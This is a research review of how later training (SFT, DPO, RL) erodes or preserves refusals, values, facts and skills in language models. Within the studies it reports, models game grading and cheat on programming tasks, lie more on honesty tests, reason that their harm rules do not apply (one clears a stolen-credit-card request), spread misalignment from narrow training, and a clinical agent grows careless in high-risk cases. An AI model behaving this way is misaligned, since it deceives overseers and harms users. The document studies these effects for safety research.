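RL can oppose a value more persistently than a few examples can, because it keeps rewarding the model for breaking its own rules. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) tested this on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b after character training, which teaches a model to follow a written description of its values. The description included avoiding harm, being honest and not gaming evaluations, as well as two arbitrary preferences, for certain cheeses and for America.

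Halfway through RL that rewarded harmful answers, the character-trained models gave such answers to 60% of the test requests, compared with 82% for the original model. By the end, the rates were about the same. When the RL also rewarded following the written values on other requests, the rate still reached 65%. Character training delayed the change, but the rule against harm does not seem to have caused the delay, since a version whose description left out that rule showed about the same delay.

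The models also learned to cheat on programming tasks when cheating earned rewards. But some of their character remained outside the rewarded behavior:

- On short writing tasks unlike the programming ones, the character-trained models still gamed the grading about half as often as the original model.
- After the RL on harmful answers, they lied barely more than before on a test of honesty, while the original model lied more.
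- The preference for certain cheeses mostly survived both kinds of RL.

The preference for America often eroded, even under RL that did not reward the opposite. The same models had learned both arbitrary preferences from the same description, yet one outlasted the other, and Khursheed and colleagues do not explain why. Character training also did not protect the models on a test of agents, where every model took harmful actions more often after the RL on harmful answers.

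The character-trained models still remembered their rules, but before 92% of their harmful answers they wrote reasoning that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model. One concluded that a request about stolen credit cards was acceptable because the crime involved no violence. Reminding the models of their written values left the rate of harmful answers well above its earlier level.

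The model could always state the rule, unlike the facts that returned when researchers changed the prompt, but it no longer follows the rule when it answers. The tendency to follow it could still be stored in a suppressed form, as refusals sometimes seem to be after benign training, but the model's ability to quote the rule is no evidence either way. A relearning test would have to measure how quickly the model starts to follow the rule again.

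### Limiting the damage to other values

An OpenAI experiment seems to point the other way, because it found that training can make good behavior resist later harmful training. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used RL to reward traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for people's welfare. They then fine-tuned this model, and a version without any RL, to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. The table shows how far the scores fell on a scale from 0 to 1.

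| Test | Fall without RL | Fall after beneficial-trait RL |
|---|---|---|
| Health conversations (HealthBench) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Professional health questions | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about goals and preferences | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned the harmful behavior in the subject they were trained on, but the model with beneficial-trait RL behaved badly in unrelated areas much less. Training on one narrow kind of bad behavior can cause this wider spread, which is called emergent misalignment.

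This is compatible with the results on rewarded rule-breaking. In both experiments, the model learned the harmful behavior the new training taught, but some of its other good behavior held up better than in the comparison model. The Charter experiment also fits, because its contrary examples directly concerned the choice the researchers tested. Whether a value survives harmful training therefore depends partly on whether the test covers the behavior that the new data contradicts.

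The protection may not come from the rewarded traits. The comparison model had no RL training, so a large amount of ordinary RL might have had the same effect, as Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge. They had a model trained with the same amount of ordinary RL but used it only in their other experiments. They suggest that RL may entrench a persona, a consistent character that a model adopts across many situations. Tice and colleagues tested whether documents about aligned AI protect against emergent misalignment and found no benefit.

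The OpenAI results also show that a model's stated values don't always outlast its actions. In the model without RL, the largest fall was on questions about its goals and preferences, whereas the model with the Charter kept endorsing its rules after its choices had changed. The difference may come from the kind of contrary data used. The Charter examples showed only which crew to choose, and a model can learn to choose cheaper crews without changing how it talks about rules. Bad medical advice harms the person who asks for it, so a model that learns to give it may also learn to describe itself as the kind of AI that would do so.

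## Do the rates depend on the content or on how it was trained in?

Forgetting rates depend at least partly on how the content was trained in. When researchers keep the content the same and change when or how a model learns it, the model forgets it at a different rate. It is harder to tell whether the kind of content also matters, because models usually learn facts and refusals in very different ways. The capital of Mongolia appears in many different documents throughout pretraining. A model learns to refuse harmful requests much later, from far fewer, more similar examples. If the refusals then disappear first, the cause could be that they are refusals, or that the model learned them late, from little data and in few contexts.

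### Do models keep what they saw most?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that the amount of data determines how fast a model forgets what it learned. They treat a language model as a program that compresses text, because text the model predicts well takes fewer bits to store. Training on several datasets then amounts to compressing them together into limited space, and small datasets get little of that space.

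Their theorem considers a large pretraining dataset, a small alignment dataset and a little new data. As the new data grows, the model fits both old datasets less well, and the two losses are related by size:

N₁ × Δ₁ ≈ N₂ × Δ₂

N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the old datasets, and Δ₁ and Δ₂ measure how much worse the model fits each of them. If the pretraining data is 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data worsens about 10,000 times as much. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further. The formula has no term for content, so a fact learned from a few thousand late examples should be as fragile as a refusal.

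The proof describes a model fitted to all three datasets at once. A fine-tuned model sees the new data last and usually on its own. The theorem doesn't account for this difference, which may matter a great deal.

The experiments test the idea only indirectly. In one, Ji and colleagues saved three copies of a model during SFT and collected answers from each. They then trained later copies on earlier copies' answers, and earlier copies on later copies' answers. Across three Llama models and three datasets, the training loss was lower for the later copies in all 27 comparisons, which suggests that moving back toward the pretrained model is easier than moving away from it. But some of the gaps were tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327. The two directions also use different texts, so the loss may be lower only because the earlier copies' answers are easier to predict.

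In the other experiment, models were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of unsafe answers or negative reviews. Models given more examples in the first stage scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster and ended up lower. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

This result fits poorly with the explanation by dataset size. The formula compares datasets within one model, so it doesn't strictly rule the result out, but one would expect the effects of a tenfold larger alignment dataset to be harder to remove. Ji and colleagues answer that the models with more positive training had moved further from their pretrained state and so returned toward it faster. That explains the speed of the fall better than it explains why those models ended up worse. Guo and colleagues found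 that giving models forty times as much safety data did somewhat reduce the damage from later training, but their later training was benign, while Ji and colleagues' conflicted with the earlier training.

### The same data, earlier or later

To separate the effect of when a model sees data from the effect of how much it sees, researchers have to move the same data between training stages. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, using a model with 135 million weights. They pretrained it on web text, post-trained it on texts about music and finally fine-tuned it on chemistry. The model saw each music text exactly once, in either pretraining or post-training, and the share placed in pretraining ranged from none to all.

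Moving music texts into pretraining made the model worse at predicting music right after post-training. But after the model was then trained on chemistry, it predicted music better than a model that had seen all the music texts in post-training. Splitting the texts between the two stages gave the best overall results. The total amount of music text was fixed, so the benefit must have come from when the model saw it.

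In another version of the experiment, post-training continued until the model stopped improving on music. Right after post-training, the models predicted music about equally well whether or not they had seen any in pretraining, but those that had seen it forgot less during the later chemistry training.

Feng and colleagues explain the result with a simple two-layer network. If specialist data appears during pretraining, the network develops features used only for that data, and later training on another subject does not change them. Without early exposure, post-training has to change features that the network also uses for general text, and the next round of training reverses those changes. This explanation does not depend on whether the data teaches a fact or a behavior. Early exposure also helped when general instructions replaced the music texts, and in models with a billion weights. But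 the researchers measured only how well the models predicted text, because models this small answer most test questions nearly at random.

Earlier work that Feng and colleagues cite had found that mixing specialist data into pretraining improves performance in that specialty. In that work, the pretraining data for a billion-weight model repeated the same specialist texts about 33 times, scattered among general text. When the model was then fine-tuned on those texts, it overfitted less and forgot less general knowledge than a model that had not been trained on them before. Repeating texts seems to do less harm when the repeats are spread thinly through other material than when they come in a block.

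### The last text before post-training

The clearest example of a model's earlier training affecting how well it retains refusals comes from *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026). Lu, Tang and Cavallaro trained copies of a partly pretrained, billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 500 million more tokens each, using a different source for each copy. One copy was trained on web text and another on safety text, which consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. All the copies then went through the same SFT, which taught them to refuse.

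After SFT, the two copies refused about equally often. DPO on ordinary preference data then lowered the web copy's refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points and the safety copy's by 24.0. RL on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers lowered the rates by 16.9 and 6.1 points. The copies learned this task equally well, so learning less does not explain why the safety copy kept more of its refusals.

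Lu and colleagues also trained two copies of the model on both safety text and filtered web text, in opposite orders. The table shows how many percentage points the refusal rate fell under DPO on three sets of harmful requests.

| Order of the two texts | AdvBench | BeaverTails | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety text last | 2.6 | 25.2 | 34.8 |
| Safety text first | 12.7 | 44.2 | 50.7 |

Both copies were trained on the same texts in the same amounts, so a rule based only on the size of each dataset can't explain the difference. The result need not conflict with the benefit of early exposure, because data mixed into the whole of pretraining also appears near its end, whereas here 500 million tokens of other text followed the safety text.

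The content of the final text mattered too. Prose about norms and AI governance gave no consistent protection, even though it contained more explicit refusals than the safety text did, and mathematical text gave no protection at all.

Two results limit how much protection developers can expect. It shrank from 9.1 points to about 0.5 when Lu and colleagues added the same 500 million tokens to a model already trained on 4 trillion. What survived was also a general tendency to refuse. The safety copy refused more harmless requests too, and a separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were.

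### Repetition and variety

The amount of training depends on both how many different texts a model sees and how often it sees each one. Sheikh's results on an old mathematical ability suggested that repetition makes a skill fragile, but the pattern was different for a newly taught skill, multiplication in base 7. Sheikh reports that after a pass through everyday instructions, the model that had repeated the same solutions lost 29.9% of its accuracy, while a model that had seen every solution once lost 23.4% and one that had seen a new solution each time it returned to a problem lost 33.4%. Variety made the model better at the skill initially but didn't make the skill last longer.

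The distinction between learning and retention also matters for facts. O'Neill and colleagues found that training a model on one repeated statement of a new fact for 192 steps instead of 24 made it no better at applying the fact or combining it with others. Using 24 different recall and restatement examples did help, but this result is about how well the model learned the fact, not how long it kept it. Chang and colleagues found that paraphrased facts usually faded more slowly than repeated ones, but from a smaller initial gain.

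Varied training examples are a plausible reason why facts outlast refusals, but there is little direct evidence for this. To test it, researchers would need to teach the same refusal behavior with varied examples and with uniform ones, then compare how much of it is forgotten in each case.

### What the new data resembles

There is stronger evidence that the rates depend on overlap with the new data. New facts did the most damage to the old facts they resembled. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, safety training removed unsafe content faster than training on ordinary tasks did, but only when it dealt with the same kind of unsafe content.

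Ordinary instruction data contains thousands of granted requests, so it overlaps with refusals more than with most facts. Fine-tuning on it is therefore more likely to affect refusals, and a finding that refusals were forgotten first may reflect the researcher's choice of data.

Overlap may matter less when researchers try to undo a change. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) trained models to misbehave on one kind of task, and they usually misbehaved most on tests of the same kind. Training them to behave well again brought misbehavior close to zero in most cases, whichever task had caused it.

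How well values persist depends on whether the new examples differ in the values they express. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that SFT gives a model a profile of opinions that largely persists through later preference optimization. In the usual preference datasets, the preferred and rejected answers express much the same values, so they provide little training signal to change the profile. With artificial pairs that differed sharply in their values, the same type of training could override it. A study that used only the usual datasets might have concluded that values are durable after barely testing whether they are.

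### How far the new training moves the model

The kind of later training makes a difference as well. *RL's Razor* proposes that forgetting depends on how far the model's answers on the new task move from those of the starting model. The distance is the KL divergence. For each possible answer y, let p(y) be its probability in the starting model and q(y) its probability after training:

KL = sum over all answers of p(y) × ln(p(y)/q(y))

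Suppose a model is asked to name an even digit and gives one of three answers. The table shows two ways of learning this task.

| Answer | Starting model | Trained by reward | Trained on examples that all say "4" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "2" | 60% | 74% | 1% |
| "4" | 20% | 25% | 98% |
| "7" | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| KL from the starting model | 0 | 0.43 | 2.74 |

Both trained models are right 99% of the time, but the one trained on examples has moved more than six times as far from the original model. Any even digit earns the reward, so the model trained with the reward can keep favoring "2". Training on the examples removes that preference, although the task doesn't require its removal.

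The main experiments in *RL's Razor* trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. Each task had dozens of runs with different settings, so that SFT and RL models could be compared when they had learned the new task equally well. The RL models kept nearly all of their performance on six older benchmarks, while the SFT models lost more the better they became at the new task. KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models. In a small image classifier it accounted for 96%, compared with 34–58% for measures of how far the weights had moved.

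Learning from answers the model already tends to give seems to protect old abilities, even without RL. In the image classifier, SFT on the correct labels calculated to move the model least caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on answers from a model already trained by RL did about as well as RL. On the chemistry questions, a simple method that trained the model only on its own correct answers behaved much like full RL. A method that used other models' answers, including wrong ones to avoid, behaved like SFT.

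*Retaining by Doing* reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Removing the penalty that some RL methods include for moving away from the starting model had little effect on forgetting in most cases. SFT on answers written by the starting model was not enough to prevent forgetting, but collecting fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced it substantially.

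A mathematical model in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives one reason the training method could matter. It treats a language model as a mixture of old and new behavior. If the SFT data contains only new behavior, the best-fitting mixture gives the old behavior no weight. The objective that corresponds to RL can keep both, but RL learns from samples of the model's own output. Once the old behavior becomes rare, a batch may contain no example of it, and training can no longer sustain it.

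### Where the distance is measured

RL does not always prevent forgetting. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models on five recent tasks, one after another, including navigation, geometry and financial charts. Both SFT and RL caused substantial forgetting of the earlier tasks. Luo, Wang and colleagues suspect that older experiments made RL look better because the tasks were already familiar from pretraining.

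They also object to measuring KL divergence on the new task. What matters for an old task, they argue, is how far the model has moved on that task's own prompts, and they prove a limit:

loss of average reward on the old task ≤ B × √(H × D/2)

B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and D is the average KL divergence per token on the old prompts. If rewards run from 0 to 1, answers have at most 200 tokens and D is 0.0001, the average reward can fall by at most 0.1. The distance on the new task can replace D only if the old and new tasks are similar enough.

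This objection is especially important for refusals. A model can change very little on mathematics problems but a lot on questions about poisons, and a distance measured on the mathematics problems wouldn't show the second change. *RL's Razor* included no benchmark for refusals or values.

### RL after SFT

Developers often use RL after SFT, and it may also repair what SFT has damaged. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) trained models to make 24 from the values of four playing cards. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the harder test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, so a model had to reason with unfamiliar values.

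A Llama model learned the answer format first. Its accuracy under the changed rule then peaked early in SFT and declined, while its accuracy under the training rule kept rising. RL recovered much of the lost accuracy if it started from a middle stage of SFT, but seldom exceeded the early peak. If RL started too early or too late, the model got too few or too many answers right for the rewards to be informative.

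Jin and colleagues also ran SFT on worked solutions and then RL on mathematics, and tracked several kinds of content in the same model. The table shows the scores of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The first column gives its scores at the point during SFT when its average on tasks unlike the training data was highest.

| Test | Best point in SFT | End of SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 67.1 | 65.7 | 71.4 |
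| Graduate-level questions (SuperGPQA) | 27.7 | 26.4 | 32.1 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 61.4 | 52.1 | 52.3 |
| Safety | 74.5 | 70.1 | 72.9 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 67.0 | 59.5 | 65.2 |

Instruction following fell most, and RL barely restored it, though RL did recover most of the loss in safety and truthfulness. Safety was not the most fragile content in a smaller Qwen model either, where it fell by 6.3 points, less than truthfulness, instruction following or MMLU-Pro did.

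The figures are rough. All the MMLU-Pro scores are multiples of one seventieth, which suggests the test had only 70 questions. If so, the drop during SFT would be a single question. Using the best point in SFT as the baseline also makes the later decline look larger. The models began as base models, which usually have had little safety training, so they may have had little refusal behavior to forget.

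### Does RL also preserve refusals and values?

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, tested this on refusals, using RL with rewards for correct answers in mathematics and programming. On average, the rate of harmful answers fell by 3 percentage points after RL and rose by 25 after SFT. But the SFT models had been trained and released by other developers, who used different data, and several of the RL models refused little even before RL, including one that gave harmful answers to 63% of the requests in the largest test.

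A fairer comparison uses only the models that started from the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 assistant. On the largest test, with 1,000 requests, the assistant gave harmful answers 9.9% of the time. The rate was 15.7% after RL and 27.5% and 50.3% in the two SFT models. RL therefore did less damage than SFT but still did some, which does not show in the average over all models and tests. The arithmetic training that lowered the web-trained OLMo copy's refusal rate by 16.9 points was also RL with a reward for correct answers.

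Cho and colleagues provide a useful explanation of when RL should leave safety alone. In their model, RL multiplies the probability of each way of answering by a factor that depends on how often it earns the reward:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(success rate/β)

A smaller β lets the model move further. If safe and unsafe ways of answering succeed equally often, their shares stay the same, however much the model improves. RL makes the unsafe ways more common if they succeed more often.

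In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026), SFT taught a model handling medication refill requests to ask questions before deciding. RL then raised its overall score from 0.318 to as much as 0.431, mainly by making it ask fewer questions. In high-risk cases, where the questions mattered most, its score fell from 0.195 to between 0.032 and 0.043, below the 0.151 it scored before SFT. The reward favored efficiency, and most cases were harmless enough that asking fewer questions raised the overall score.

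The advantage of RL can become a danger when the reward openly favors harm. *Bait* (2026) concludes from its own results and several other studies of agents that RL with harmful rewards destroys safety behavior more thoroughly than SFT on harmful examples, while preserving the model's abilities. Khursheed and colleagues likewise found that RL weakened models' adherence to a written rule against harm, even though the models could still recite it.

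For broader values, the evidence is sparse and mixed. In Seawell and colleagues' experiment, compassion scores were lower after RL than after SFT. In Baines and colleagues' experiment, Charter documents influenced a model's choices much less after RL than after SFT. Neither experiment cleanly compared forgetting, because the data or the starting point differed between the two methods. It is reasonable to expect RL to cause less forgetting of abilities that the reward doesn't depend on, but this gives little reassurance about a value that lowers the model's reward.

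### Four contents with the same history

No published experiment appears to have taught one model a fact, a skill, a format and a value in the same stage and with the same amount of training, then tracked all four through later training. Several come close in different ways.

Ung and colleagues used about the same number of examples for most of their safety and ability tasks, and Zhao and colleagues trained their models on unsafe content and ordinary tasks at the same time. In both experiments, the gap in forgetting between the two kinds of content shrank or disappeared when the models were further trained on some of the later data.

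In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) compared kinds of content that were all learned in pretraining. They pretrained models on nine mixtures of text, ranked them on 20 benchmarks and checked whether the rankings survived SFT. Rankings on science and common sense held up fairly well, with average correlations above 0.5, while those on word meaning and paraphrase were less stable. So content from the same training stage doesn't all respond to SFT in the same way. However, a stable ranking doesn't show that little was forgotten, since every model could lose 20 points without the order changing.

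Other comparisons keep the kind of content fixed. Sheikh's models lost their newly taught multiplication much more easily than their older mathematical ability, although both were skills. But content trained in the same way doesn't always last equally well. Khursheed and colleagues' models learned two arbitrary preferences from the same description but kept one better than the other. Pretraining may have taught the models more arguments for or against one of them.

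In the missing experiment, giving each content the same amount of training would leave the format much stronger than the facts, because a model can learn a sign-off at the end of every answer from a few dozen examples but takes much longer to learn a hundred new facts. Training each content until the model performs equally well on it wouldn't be enough either, because Feng and colleagues' music models performed equally well before the chemistry training and still forgot at different rates. For a convincing test, researchers would need to vary the amount and stage of training for each of the four contents, then check whether the contents are still forgotten at different rates.
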